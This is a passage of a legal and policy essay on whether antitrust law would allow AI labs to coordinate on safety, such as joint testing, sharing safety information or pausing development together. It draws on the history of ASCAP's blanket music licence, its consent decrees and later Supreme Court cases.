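# Antitrust and agreements between rivals: what the history of collective licensing implies for safety coordination among AI labs

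## The law on agreements between competitors, and what AI labs want to agree on

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, limits what rival companies may agree with one another. Its main target is the cartel, in which firms that should be competing agree on prices, sales territories or output, which harms their customers. But courts and agencies have allowed some agreements between rivals. Songwriters license their music jointly, manufacturers pool patents, and industries write safety standards in committees. The companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level (frontier developers, or labs for short) now want to make agreements too, and much of the guidance on whether these would be legal has to come from those older cases.

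AI labs want to coordinate because they are racing each other. A lab that spends an extra six months on testing may lose customers to one that doesn't, so each has a reason to skip precautions that all of them would rather take. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that coordination could stop this race to the bottom, and lists seven forms it might take, from pooled computing power to a joint halt in development.

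Most of these proposals take one of three forms. Labs could adopt common safety commitments, such as promising to run the same tests for dangerous capabilities before releasing a model. They could share safety information. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, arranged for its members to do this in March 2025. Or labs could slow down together, either through a coordinated pause, where they stop specified development under shared conditions, or through pacing, where they keep improving capabilities but more slowly. In a September 2026 class action, paying subscribers accused four companies of agreeing to slow down (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

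### What Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids

The American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which Congress passed in 1890 and which is now codified at *15 USC 1*. It makes illegal every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade" between American states or with foreign countries. A court applying it must decide whether there was an agreement, whether the agreement restrained trade, which test of legality to use and, if that test allows a defence, whether the defendants' justification is a kind the law accepts.

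Section 1 applies only if there is an agreement. A lab that decides on its own to hold back a model has not broken it, however much its customers wanted the model, and the plaintiffs in the 2026 suit do not object to a company slowing down alone. Rivals also do not break Section 1 merely by watching each other and acting alike. The agreement does not have to be signed, since a meeting of minds is enough. In a criminal case, the agreement is itself the offence, whether or not anyone acted on it.

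OpenAI's 2018 charter shows how fine this line can be. The company promised that if a safety-conscious project with the right values came close to building artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most valuable work) before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Felstead reads the promise to stop competing, taken alone, as a unilateral act outside Section 1. The promise to assist is harder to classify that way, because the rival would presumably have to accept the help and the charter provides for "case-by-case agreements". A deal under which one lab leaves the field could well be an unlawful restriction of output.

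If courts read "restraint of trade" literally, the law would outlaw much of ordinary business. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce the antitrust laws, gives the example of two people who form a partnership. They restrain trade in some sense, but they may be doing nothing wrong. The Supreme Court therefore held in *Standard Oil* (1911) that the phrase means *undue* restraint. Only unreasonable restraints are illegal, and most antitrust doctrine is about how to identify them.

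### Per se illegality, the quick look and the rule of reason

Courts are hardest on horizontal agreements, which are agreements between competitors. They treat a few types as illegal per se, meaning that they condemn any agreement of that type without asking what it did or why the parties made it. Under the Supreme Court's *Ohio v. American Express Co.* (2018), this category covers a small group of restraints that almost always reduce competition and output. The standard examples are price fixing, market division and bid rigging, for which the FTC says "no defense or justification is allowed".

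An output restriction is an agreement between rivals to make, develop or sell less than they otherwise would. The economic objection to it is the same as to price fixing, because scarcity pushes prices up even if the rivals never agree on a price. On its face, a pause agreement between AI labs looks much like an output restriction.

However, courts may decline to apply the per se rule to an arrangement they have little experience with, or where rivals must agree on something for the product to exist. The standard example of such a product is college football, from a 1984 Supreme Court case. Unless the teams agree on the size of the field and the number of players, there are no games to sell.

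Courts also use a shortened review, the "quick look", when an agreement falls outside the per se types but anyone with a rudimentary grasp of economics could see that it hurts customers. The plaintiff can then skip the detailed proof of harm, and the defendants have to begin by justifying the agreement. The wording of the test for obvious harm comes from *California Dental* (1999), in which the Supreme Court decided that a dental association's limits on advertising were not obviously harmful enough for a quick look. Courts can also use a quick look to clear a plainly harmless agreement. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs American college sport, asked for that in *National Collegiate Athletic Assn. v. Alston* (2021), and the Supreme Court refused.

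Everything else goes to the rule of reason, the presumptive test, under which a court weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The burden of proof moves back and forth:

1. The plaintiff must prove that the restraint has a substantial anticompetitive effect that harms consumers in the relevant market. Direct proof would be higher prices, lower output or worse quality. Indirect proof combines the defendants' market power with some evidence that the restraint harms competition.
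2. If the plaintiff manages this, the defendants must show a procompetitive reason for the restraint.
3. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could reasonably have achieved the same benefits by less anticompetitive means.

The first step is hard to pass. American Express forbade shops to steer customers towards cards with lower fees, and the governments that sued over this proved that its fees to shops had gone up. They lost because the Supreme Court wanted evidence about card transactions as a whole, including cardholders' rewards as well as shops' fees, and the number of transactions had grown by 30% between 2008 and 2013.

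That was a vertical agreement, between a card company and its merchants. Horizontal agreements are easier for plaintiffs to challenge because the Court has sometimes condemned agreements between competitors without first defining the market precisely, as it acknowledged in a footnote to the same opinion. A pause would probably make the first step easier still, because the parties would be agreeing to hold back development. A plaintiff would hardly need an economist to identify the lost output, though putting a value on it would be harder.

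### Which justifications count

At the second step, the defendants must show a benefit to competition: a better product, a lower cost, a wider choice, or something that could not exist unless rivals cooperated. *Alston* is a good guide to what counts as such a benefit. In that case, college athletes challenged the NCAA's limits on what colleges could give them. *Antitrust Leading Case* (2021) recounts that the trial court used the rule of reason because it accepted that selling athletic contests requires some cooperation. By the end, the NCAA's only remaining defence was that amateurism gives viewers a product distinct from professional sport.

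The NCAA's defence partly succeeded. The trial court upheld the limits on pay unrelated to education but struck down the limits on education-related benefits, such as graduate scholarships, which it found "patently and inexplicably stricter than is necessary". A unanimous Supreme Court affirmed. The NCAA had also argued that its members serve undergraduate education and are not commercial enterprises. The justices replied that they regularly refuse such special exemptions, and that anyone who thinks an industry deserves one should ask Congress. They added that a defendant cannot save a restraint by relabelling it a feature of the product, so labs could not simply describe a joint delay as part of what makes their models safe. Defendants do not, however, have to prove that they chose the least restrictive means available, a test the justices thought would be too intrusive.

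Under the rule of reason, a court can count it as a benefit if a safety agreement between labs gives customers models they can trust, because those models are better products. It is much harder for a court to count a lower chance of catastrophe, since that benefits everybody, whether or not they are customers.

### Ancillary restraints

Another way out of per se condemnation goes back to *United States v. Addyston Pipe & Steel*, which William Howard Taft decided as a federal appeals judge in 1898. Six makers of cast-iron pipe had divided cities among themselves. When a city asked for bids, they privately chose which of them would win, and the others submitted higher bids for show. They argued that their prices were reasonable and that they had only been protecting themselves from ruinous competition. Taft refused to consider these arguments because the agreement's only purpose was to suppress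 competition.

He contrasted it with restraints that serve a lawful main transaction. For example, the seller of a business may promise the buyer not to open a rival one nearby, or partners may promise not to compete with their own partnership. Such a promise is an ancillary restraint, a limit on competition that is reasonably necessary to a larger, legitimate joint activity, and it is lawful if it goes no further than that activity requires. Lawyers still call a restraint that serves no such activity "naked".

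The Justice Department and the FTC included the same idea in their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they issued in 2000 and withdrew in December 2024. The agencies said they would apply the rule of reason even to a type of agreement that is normally per se illegal, if the parties were combining their activities in a way that raised efficiency and the restraint was reasonably necessary to achieve the benefits. For example, two labs might build a shared model for testing biological-weapons risk and agree that neither will sell it or put the other's confidential data into its own products. Those limits would serve a joint project, whereas an agreement that both will stop training for six months would not, unless the labs could point to joint work that needed the stop.

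### Who can sue, and for what

The Justice Department can bring civil suits and is the only body that can prosecute. Every violation of Section 1 is a felony, with fines of up to $100 million for a company (more if the gains or losses were large enough) and up to ten years in prison for an individual. In practice, the department reserves criminal charges for naked or per se unlawful restraints, according to *Antitrust Statutes*, a chapter of its manual for federal prosecutors. The FTC does not technically enforce the Sherman Act, but it can order a company to stop the same conduct under the FTC Act's ban on unfair methods of competition. State attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents or under their states' own antitrust laws.

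Private plaintiffs bring most antitrust suits, according to the FTC's guide to enforcement. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, anyone whom a violation has injured "in his business or property" can recover three times the proven loss (treble damages), plus a reasonable attorney's fee. They have four years to sue and can also ask the court to forbid the conduct. The Justice Department has explained that Congress made the award so large because antitrust cases are expensive, and private parties would otherwise have too little reason to bring them. The sums add up quickly for a mass-market product. If a court found that a pause had cost each of the leading labs' many subscribers $5 a month in lost value for a year, it would award each of them $180.

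Government cases often end in a consent decree, a court order that settles the case on agreed terms and that the court can enforce. (The FTC has its own version, the consent order, which a company can sign without admitting that it broke the law.) A decree can end an arrangement or let it continue under conditions, sometimes for decades.

### The European rule

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also governs agreements between competitors, in two stages, which *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) sets out with AI companies in mind. Article 101(1) prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" whose object or effect is to restrict competition. A restriction by object is an agreement so harmful by nature that nobody has to prove its effects. Common examples include agreements to limit output and payments to a competitor to delay a launch. For other agreements,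 the authority must examine the effects on the market. Article 101(3) then exempts an agreement that meets four conditions: it improves production or distribution or promotes technical or economic progress; consumers get a fair share of the benefit; the restrictions are indispensable to achieving it; and the parties do not gain the power to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned. The parties must prove all four. In theory, even a restriction by object can qualify, which makes European law slightly more lenient than the American per se rule, but such cases tend to be difficult to win. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

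### Why compare AI labs with songwriters

American composers and publishers founded ASCAP, the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers, in 1914. It is a collecting society, which licenses many creators' rights together and shares out the fees. Its members' songs compete for radio airtime, yet ASCAP sells them at a common price through a "blanket" licence to everything it represents. On that description, thousands of rivals are openly fixing prices. The government sued, and ASCAP went on operating under a consent decree.

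Collective licensing is the type of agreement between competitors that antitrust law treats with the most suspicion. For most of a century, courts have had to work out what it made possible that separate licensing could not, and on what conditions it could continue. The questions included whether a member could still license its songs alone, and who set the fee when the licensing society and a broadcaster could not agree. Labs with a common safety commitment would face similar questions, such as whether a member may set itself a different standard, or who decides that a model has failed a test.

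A blanket licence sets a joint price, but it also puts more music on the market than separate deals would, because a radio station could hardly find and bargain with every songwriter it might want to play. A pause, by contrast, holds products back, so customers have less for as long as it lasts. Common tests and shared incident reports are closer to the licence, since neither has to keep anything from buyers, although a test that every model must pass can delay a release, and a report on an unreleased model can reveal a rival's plans. Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold most joint testing and incident sharing under the rule of reason, but sees a considerable risk that they would condemn an agreement to pause as illegal per se.

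## 1914–1950: how composers' joint licensing came under consent decrees

### Why composers pooled their rights

From 1909, American copyright law gave composers the exclusive right to perform their music in public for profit. Restaurants and hotels still refused to pay, arguing that they charged for food and drink and provided the music free. According to *Music Copyright Associations and the Antitrust Laws* (Goodman, 1950), this refusal led the composers Victor Herbert and John Philip Sousa, the copyright lawyer Nathan Burkan and several others to found ASCAP in 1914.

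Herbert sued Shanley's, a Broadway restaurant where professional singers had performed the title song of his comic opera *Sweethearts*. The lower courts sided with the restaurant because it did not charge admission. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed them in *Herbert v. Shanley Co.* (1917). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "if music did not pay it would be given up." He reasoned that diners pay for the music as part of their bill, and that a restaurant hires an orchestra to make money, whether or not it succeeds.

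After that, every hotel, dance hall and theatre that used copyrighted music to attract customers needed permission. The law set minimum damages of $250 for each infringement, so a radio station that played 200 unlicensed songs in a day would later risk about $50,000. Songwriters could not monitor every restaurant, and even publishing companies could not detect most infringements, but ASCAP could send people to listen. It brought scores of lawsuits, and by the early 1920s it had licensed nearly every kind of business that used music.

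### How a blanket licence works

A composer who joins ASCAP gives it the right to license performances of all their songs, including ones not yet written, but not stage performances of operas and musicals. ASCAP pools these rights and sells each user a blanket licence to the whole pool. According to the Justice Department's *Memorandum of the United States in Support of the Joint Motion* (2000), the fee is usually a percentage of the user's revenue, though it may be a fixed sum or depend on something like seating capacity. It does not depend on which songs the user plays, or how often. ASCAP watches for unlicensed performances, surveys what its customers play, deducts its costs from the fees and divides the rest among its members.

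ASCAP at first paid members according to how often their songs were performed, but counting the performances cost so much that nothing was left for the composers. In 1921 it changed to a grading system. Half the net income went to publishers and half to writers, and a committee of twelve songwriters graded themselves and their colleagues on popularity, prestige, seniority and merit. By the late 1940s a writer in the lowest grade received $20 a year and one in the highest received $19,000.

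Pooling reduces paperwork, as a made-up example shows. Suppose there are 1,000 composers and 5,000 radio stations, and every station wants to be free to play anything. Separate deals would require 1,000 × 5,000 = 5,000,000 licences. If everyone goes through one society, each composer and each station signs once, which makes 6,000 contracts. At $10 of paperwork per contract, the cost falls from $50 million to $60,000. The saving would be smaller in practice, since no station plays every composer. But even if each station played only 100 of them, separate deals would require 500,000 licences, and each station would have to know in advance which 100.

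Two episodes suggest that the problem was real. In 1935 the film company Warner Brothers took its music publishers out of ASCAP, expecting to earn more by licensing alone. The major radio stations dropped Warner's songs, which had made up over a fifth of ASCAP's catalogue, rather than sign separate contracts, and Warner rejoined within eight months. In 1937 Nebraska banned societies like ASCAP. Eleven copyright holders then sued night clubs, dance halls, hotels and a roller rink on their own behalf, and won. Small businesses could not trace the owners of thousands of songs but could still be sued by them. Tavern keepers themselves helped get the ban repealed in 1945.

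Timberg, in *The Antitrust Aspects of Merchandising Modern Music*, adds that a blanket licence works somewhat like insurance, because its holder can't be sued by any ASCAP member and so need not worry about which one owns a tune. Timberg, who represented the government when it rewrote ASCAP's consent decree in 1950, was less impressed by the comparison that ASCAP's defenders could draw with patent pools, since patent pools that restrain trade are also illegal.

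The blanket licence also ends price competition between composers, even if nobody set out to raise prices. A station that has already paid for the whole catalogue saves no money by choosing a cheaper song, so a composer gains nothing by offering one.

### Radio, BMI and the 1941 decree

ASCAP licensed the first radio stations free or for a nominal sum. Once advertisers began paying for airtime, it wanted a share. In 1933 it charged stations 4% of their gross income, and a five-year contract the following year raised this to 5%. In the 1940 negotiations it asked the national networks to pay as well, for the first time, with an opening demand of 7.5%.

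The broadcasters had little alternative to ASCAP, whose songs made up roughly 98% of the music performed in the United States when the government sued in 1941. So they created their own supplier, Broadcast Music, Inc. (BMI), and in January 1941 they stopped playing ASCAP music. For ten months, American radio relied on BMI's small catalogue and songs whose copyright had expired.

The government had sued ASCAP in 1934, but government lawyers had the trial adjourned after four days. On 5 February 1941 the government brought criminal charges against ASCAP and its board under the Sherman Act, and on 26 February it filed a civil suit with the same allegations. It alleged that ASCAP's members had combined to license only through the society and so eliminated competition among themselves. It also alleged that the society insisted on blanket licences, refused to license users who had protested about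 its fees, and let the large publishers run it at the expense of other members.

The civil case was over within a week. On 4 March the court entered a consent decree with these main terms:

- ASCAP could no longer hold exclusive rights to its members' songs, so a member could also license a song directly.
- It could not charge different prices to similar users.
- It had to offer radio stations a per-program licence, with a fee that depended on how much ASCAP music they used.
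- A network's licence had to cover the local stations that carried its programmes.
- The general membership, and no longer the sitting directors, would choose the board.

Nine days later ASCAP, its president and all its directors pleaded no contest to the criminal charges. Goodman puts the total fines at $35,250. BMI accepted a similar decree at about the same time, even though its owners were the customers who had complained.

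The decree did not bring ASCAP's music back to the radio, because it did not set a price for the music. Broadcasting (1941), a trade magazine, reported that the broadcasters' executive committee was still considering ASCAP's proposed contracts on 9 September, six months after the decree took effect. One point of dispute was the per-program licence. NAB Reports (1941), the bulletin of the National Association of Broadcasters, complained that ASCAP had attached a minimum charge of 2% of a station's entire receipts, which the bulletin considered a violation of the decree.

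The per-program licence was also expensive. In May, Variety (1941) printed a scale under which a broadcaster would pay 10% of its net receipts from commercial music shows. The networks eventually accepted a blanket licence at 2.75% of all income. At those rates, a broadcaster would have saved money by paying per program only if music shows brought in less than roughly 28% of its income.

The Mutual network settled with ASCAP first, and the others followed that autumn. ASCAP had demanded 7.5% but signed a nine-year contract at 2.75%. The decree may have helped lower the rate, but the networks had also shown that they could broadcast without ASCAP's music. BMI stayed in business and sold blanket licences as well. This is good evidence that blanket licences were useful to buyers, since the broadcasters had designed BMI themselves and could have chosen any other kind of licence.

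### *Alden-Rochelle*: what the first decree missed

The 1941 decree dealt mainly with radio, and film music was licensed differently. A composer gave the film producer permission to record a song on the soundtrack (the synchronisation right), while ASCAP kept the right to perform it. Producers rented films only to cinemas that held an ASCAP licence. The cinema owner had not chosen the music, could not remove it and often booked the film before learning what was in it.

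In *Alden-Rochelle, Inc. v. ASCAP* (1948), 164 cinema operators challenged this arrangement in the federal court in New York. They had filed the suit in 1942 but left it inactive for years. ASCAP's announcement in August 1947 that it would raise cinema fees led them to revive it. The increases averaged about 300%, according to Motion Picture Daily, and Goodman reports that some reached 1,200 to 1,500%. ASCAP withdrew the increases, but too late to stop the trial.

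Judge Vincent Leibell held that ASCAP had violated the antitrust laws, even though he found its existing cinema fees "very reasonable". The offence was the power to fix the price, and the attempted increase showed how ASCAP could use that power. The cinemas won an injunction but no damages, because they could not prove that they had lost anything. AI subscribers who sue over a pause could also struggle to prove a loss.

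ASCAP members had been formally free to license their music directly since 1941. Nordbye (1948), in *M. Witmark & Sons v. Jensen*, a Minnesota case decided two months later, explained why this freedom was of little use to cinemas. A cinema rarely had time to find all the copyright owners between learning what music a film contained and showing it. A member who wanted to issue a licence had to notify ASCAP and get the consent of the composer, the author and the publisher. Even then, the fee went into ASCAP's common fund. One witness had never heard of a cinema owner approaching anyone except ASCAP. Nordbye found that ASCAP controlled at least 80% of the music in sound films, and he refused to enforce its members' copyrights against the cinemas they had sued.

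Some film producers had a reason to leave things as they were. They owned music publishers that belonged to ASCAP, and those publishers received about 18.5% of its income (37% of the publishers' half). In his later opinion on the remedy, Leibell called the arrangement a scheme based on splitting the two rights. He required ASCAP's members to stop doing this, so that a producer who bought permission to record a song would also buy permission for cinemas to play it.

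The reason for pooling did not extend to films. A radio station needs quick access to songs by thousands of writers, but a film producer chooses the music in advance and already negotiates with its owners over the recording. Including the performance right in that negotiation would take little extra work. The Justice Department later summarised the ruling as finding no efficiency justification for collective licensing to cinemas or producers. The society therefore had a good defence for licensing radio stations collectively, but a poor one for using the same form of licence with cinemas. AI labs should likewise expect courts to judge each of their joint activities separately.

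### The terms of 1950

An appeals court put Leibell's injunction on hold, and ASCAP and the government negotiated a new decree, which the court entered on 14 March 1950. Leibell withdrew his judgment the same day. Harrison's Reports (1950), a film-trade weekly, published the cinema owners' announcement that they had achieved everything they wanted. The new decree barred ASCAP from licensing cinemas for film music or suing them over it. ASCAP had to offer each producer a single licence covering every showing in the country, and its directors could not vote on those licences if they had a financial interest in a film producer.

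For other users, the 1950 decree kept some of the 1941 terms, strengthened others and added a way to settle prices.

ASCAP's rights remained non-exclusive, so members could undercut the society by licensing their work themselves. This answered the original charge that they had agreed to sell only through it. The new decree also made it easier to leave, by barring ASCAP from tying members to long exclusive contracts and from penalising former members in how it shared out the money. Both practices had made it hard for BMI to recruit songwriters. A separate decree, entered the same day, barred ASCAP from making exclusive deals with foreign societies. Those deals had kept foreign music away from its American rivals.

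The new decree ordered ASCAP to issue a licence to anyone who applied in writing, whereas the 1941 decree had forbidden it to refuse to offer licences at a fee. In the past ASCAP had refused licences to users who objected to its fees. Timberg also had the boycott in mind, in which both sides had been strong enough to hold out for months while listeners, who had no part in the negotiations, went without the music.

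The ban on discrimination between similar users carried over from 1941. The criminal case had included a charge that ASCAP discriminated against some users of music, and a hotel or station that got worse terms than its neighbour had little chance of finding another supplier. The ban stopped ASCAP from singling out a customer who complained, though it did not prevent ASCAP from overcharging everyone.

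ASCAP also had to offer broadcasters a per-program licence as a genuine alternative to the blanket licence, and the 1950 decree extended this requirement to television. ASCAP had insisted on licensing all of its music or none. The Justice Department later illustrated the difference with a broadcaster that makes ten programmes, eight of them with ASCAP music, and would pay $80,000 for a blanket licence. A fair per-program fee would be $10,000 for each of the eight, plus administrative costs. If the broadcaster can buy the music for one programme directly from a little-known composer for $6,000, it saves $4,000. Under the blanket licence, it would pay the $6,000 on top of the full $80,000. This term was the least successful, at least at first. Goodman found in 1950 that users rarely applied for per-program licences.

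The new mechanism was the rate court. A user who applied for a licence could ask ASCAP to state in writing the fee it thought reasonable. If the two sides had not agreed after 60 days, the user could ask the federal court in New York to set a reasonable fee. Timberg says the drafters adapted this procedure from earlier antitrust cases in which courts had ordered companies to license their patents. It limited ASCAP's power to name its price, the abuse at the centre of *Alden-Rochelle*. It was meant to help small users in particular, who could not afford to negotiate for years and then pay the fee retroactively. ASCAP still quoted one price for the work of thousands of competitors, but the court could now set a different one.

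None of this settled whether ASCAP was legal. Timberg stresses that neither the government nor ASCAP nor the judge who signed the decree addressed the question. The government kept the right to ask for changes after five years, including ASCAP's dissolution. The Supreme Court did not decide how antitrust law should treat the blanket licence until *Broadcast Music, Inc. v. CBS* in 1979.

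## 1950–1984: the Supreme Court accepts the blanket licence

The 1950 decree settled the government's case against ASCAP, but a customer could still argue in court that the blanket licence was illegal. Radio stations were among the first to do so, after ASCAP members sued some of them for playing music without permission. The stations argued that the licence they had refused to buy was a price-fixing scheme. In *K-91, Inc. v. Gershwin Publishing Corp.* (1967), a federal appeals court rejected this defence. Both sides had accepted that a station could hardly negotiate with every copyright owner separately. Justice Byron White later recounted that the Justice Department took ASCAP's side, arguing that music needed "some kind of central licensing agency".

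Television networks needed such an agency less. There were only three of them, they had lawyers and money, and they knew in advance what music they would play because most of it came on finished soundtracks.

### What CBS asked for

CBS supplied about 7,500 programmes a year to some 200 stations. It had helped found BMI, sold its share in 1959, and held blanket licences from both societies since the late 1940s. In December 1969 the network's president wrote to both societies asking for a new kind of licence, with payments based on how much music CBS used. Both answered that they would treat the letter as an application under their consent decrees, neither of which provided for charging by use, and CBS sued.

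CBS's main claim was that composers were fixing prices through ASCAP and BMI. CBS wanted the court to make ASCAP sell its songs at standard rates per use. If that was also price fixing, CBS wanted a ban on blanket licences, with each copyright owner setting its own fee. The first request was odd for an antitrust plaintiff, because ASCAP would have had to price the use of individual songs, which is closer to ordinary price fixing than charging a single fee for the whole catalogue.

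Judge Morris Lasker heard eight weeks of evidence in 1973 and dismissed the case two years later. He found that CBS could buy its music directly from copyright owners, in 4,000 to 8,000 transactions a year. If the paperwork for each contract cost $10, as in the earlier made-up example, the total would be at most $80,000 a year, while CBS was paying millions for its blanket licences. An agency already handled thousands of similar deals over synchronisation rights. Lasker thought songwriters "would wait at CBS' door" rather than refuse to deal with it, as CBS feared.

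These findings helped ASCAP by showing that CBS had a choice. They also weakened the case for joint licensing, because a middleman is less useful to a buyer that can manage without one.

In 1977 the appeals court accepted Lasker's findings of fact but ruled for CBS. It held that the licence was price fixing, and so illegal per se, because composers had formed an organisation that set a price. Such a ruling would normally lead to a ban, but the court thought some customers might want the licence as protection against infringement suits. It would have let ASCAP keep selling it alongside some form of per-use licence.

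### The Supreme Court's reasoning

The Supreme Court reversed this decision in April 1979, by eight votes to one. White, who wrote the opinion, began with the appeals court's literal reading of "price fixing". Two business partners who agree on what to charge have literally fixed a price, but they have not broken the law. In antitrust law, the phrase is shorthand for conduct that courts have learned to condemn without examining its effects in each case, and a judge must first decide whether a practice belongs in that category. White asked whether the blanket licence looked like a practice that would almost always restrict competition and reduce output, or one that made the market work better. He also pointed out that the appeals court had undermined its own ruling, because a court cannot hold a practice illegal per se and still make an exception for customers who find it useful.

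White then considered what ASCAP was selling. A composer can sell permission to perform their own songs, but ASCAP sold immediate access to about three million songs, the freedom to choose among them at the last minute, and protection from infringement claims. It also handled sales, monitoring and lawsuits for all its members. White concluded that "the whole is truly greater than the sum of its parts" and that the licence was "to some extent, a different product", with the individual songs as its raw material. Somebody had to set a price for that product, which no single composer could do.

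In a footnote, White added that the licence was unlikely to reduce the supply of music. Any number of stations can play the same song at once, and composers still competed for shares of ASCAP's income because popular songs earned more. He wrote that the licence's advantages "may be far less obvious" for a television network than for a radio station, and that new technology might one day remove the justification for it.

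White also relied on the members' freedom to sell their music individually. They had not agreed to deal only through ASCAP. Lasker had found no legal or practical obstacle to direct licences and no conspiracy to prevent them. White concluded that CBS had "a real choice".

The consent decree counted in ASCAP's favour but gave it no immunity, since a settlement with the government does not bind customers who took no part in it. But the Justice Department and a federal court had examined ASCAP over several decades, restricted its conduct and kept the power to restrict it further. White took their willingness to let the licence continue as a sign that it might have real benefits. He found similar support in the Copyright Act of 1976, where Congress had used blanket licences for cable television and jukeboxes. A new agreement between AI labs would have no comparable history of government oversight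 or use by Congress.

The Court held only that judges must assess the blanket licence under the rule of reason. It did not decide whether the licence was lawful, and White warned that it might not survive that assessment.

Justice John Paul Stevens, the lone dissenter, agreed with White that the per se rule did not apply, but he thought the trial had already produced enough evidence to condemn ASCAP and BMI under the rule of reason. He objected only to the societies' refusal to license less than their whole catalogues, not to blanket licences as such. In 1971, for example, ASCAP had refused to license a list of 2,217 songs to NBC. He regarded the per-program licence as a miniature blanket licence because it too covered the whole catalogue.

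Stevens wrote that under a blanket licence, a network paid no more for a hit song in prime time than for an unknown tune in the background of a soap opera. ASCAP's own economist had testified that songs did not compete on price, and Stevens saw no reason why they shouldn't. ASCAP already divided its income according to how members' songs were used, and film producers had been buying performance rights individually since *Alden-Rochelle*.

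He also read Lasker's findings differently. CBS could have switched to direct licensing within about a year, but it would have kept paying for the blanket licence in the meantime and taken risks that its rivals avoided. If a company as powerful as CBS hesitated, smaller buyers had little hope of switching.

### Did buyers have a realistic alternative?

The case went back to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, where Judge Jon Newman ruled for ASCAP in *Columbia Broadcasting System, Inc. v. American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers* (1980). He decided that CBS had not proved any restraint of trade, so he did not weigh the licence's benefits against its harms. He accepted that songs did not compete on price. But price competition requires at least one buyer willing to shop around, and CBS had never tried to buy performing rights from a copyright owner. If direct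 licences were available, CBS's preference for the blanket licence explained the lack of price competition.

The alternative had to be realistic. CBS did not have to hire its own composers, for instance, before it could complain. But Newman did not think the law guaranteed CBS an instant or free changeover after thirty years of doing business another way. His best answer to Stevens was that CBS could experiment with almost no risk. If direct licensing went badly, the decree entitled CBS to apply for a blanket licence, use the music straight away and settle the fee later. Newman admitted he could not predict whether competition would follow if CBS gave up its blanket licence. Production companies chose as much as 90% of the music on network television, and they might not care what the performing rights cost.

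CBS was an unusually attractive customer, so the owners of about 750 local television stations argued that CBS's case should not decide theirs. They won at trial in 1982, when Judge Lee Gagliardi found that they had no realistic alternative to the blanket licence and barred ASCAP and BMI from licensing the music in syndicated programmes (films and series that producers sell to individual stations). The Second Circuit reversed him in *Buffalo Broadcasting Company, Inc. v. American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers* (1984), after considering three ways a station could avoid the blanket licence.

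A station could instead take a per-programme licence, which cost 9% of a programme's revenue, while the blanket licence cost between 1% and 2% of the whole station's revenue. Gagliardi put the ratio between the two rates at seven to one and thought the per-programme licence too expensive. On his figures, and ignoring deductions, a station would save money only if the programmes it licensed brought in less than a seventh of its revenue. The Second Circuit disagreed, because the stations' own negotiators had chosen in 1969 to push down the blanket rate and leave the per-programme rate alone, no one had shown that 9% was more than the music was worth, and the rate court could reduce the rate. The judges warned, however, that sellers may not price an alternative absurdly high and then treat the lack of buyers as proof that customers prefer the package.

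The stations could instead buy rights directly from composers, but there was no evidence that any of them had ever offered a composer money for music in a syndicated programme. They could also ask producers to include the music rights in the price of a programme. They asked only after they had sued, and they named no sum in their letters. Metromedia, which owned seven stations, sent its request to its own production subsidiary. The subsidiary's lawyer consulted the stations' lawyers and then wrote a careful refusal. Neither court gave this correspondence any weight.

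After these two cases, a plaintiff who says there was no alternative must have seriously tried to find one. The stations had a reason not to try, because a station that has a blanket licence and also buys a song directly pays for it twice. The Second Circuit answered that a station could drop the blanket licence and, where direct deals failed, use the per-program licences that ASCAP's decree required it to offer. In both cases, then, the court relied on safeguards that ASCAP had accepted only because the government sued it. ASCAP's victories are therefore weaker precedents for rivals who cooperate without similar safeguards.

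### Doctors' fees

Between the two ASCAP appeals, the Supreme Court had to decide whether another group of sellers had created a new product. About 1,750 doctors, roughly 70% of those practising in Maricopa County, Arizona, belonged to a foundation that set maximum fees for patients with certain insurance plans. The foundation gave each medical service a weight and multiplied it by a dollar figure to get the maximum fee. For general medicine, that figure rose from $8 in 1972 to $10 in 1974, so the maximum for a service with a weight of five would have gone from $40 to $50. Members voted on each new fee schedule. Insurers agreed to pay up to the maximum, and the doctors agreed not to ask these patients for more.

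In *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (Stevens, 1982), the Supreme Court held by four votes to three that the foundation's caps on doctors' fees were illegal per se, despite the foundation's argument that they saved patients and insurers millions of dollars. A cap agreed by competitors is still a fixed price, and it can become the usual price. Between 85% and 95% of doctors in the county were billing at or above the cap.

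The doctors compared themselves to ASCAP, but they sold medical care, which each of them could sell alone, and did not sell insurance. Stevens wrote that their agreement did not let them offer "any different product". A clinic that provided complete medical cover for a flat fee would be different, because its doctors would be running a joint business and would have to agree on its price. The insurance plans needed an agreed schedule of fees, but someone other than the doctors could have written it. The same foundation also administered a programme for foster children, and a state agency set the maximum fees for it.

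Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting, doubted that the two cases differed. He argued that the doctors remained free to set their own fees for other patients, that insurers had chosen to join, and that the foundation, much like ASCAP, offered a cheaper way to provide a familiar service. He had a point, because whether something counts as a new product depends partly on how one describes it. The firmer distinction is probably that ASCAP had to set a price in order to sell a licence to its whole catalogue, whereas someone other than the doctors could set the doctors' fees.

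The foundation also argued that judges knew too little about health care to apply the per se rule to it. Stevens replied that the rule against price fixing is the same in every industry. Courts may hesitate to apply it to an unfamiliar type of agreement, but not to a familiar type just because they don't know the industry. AI labs therefore could not escape the per se rule just by pointing out that their industry is new.

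### College football on television

Unlike the doctors, who could have practised without their agreement, college football teams cannot play without agreeing on rules. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court considered how far that need could justify other restrictions.

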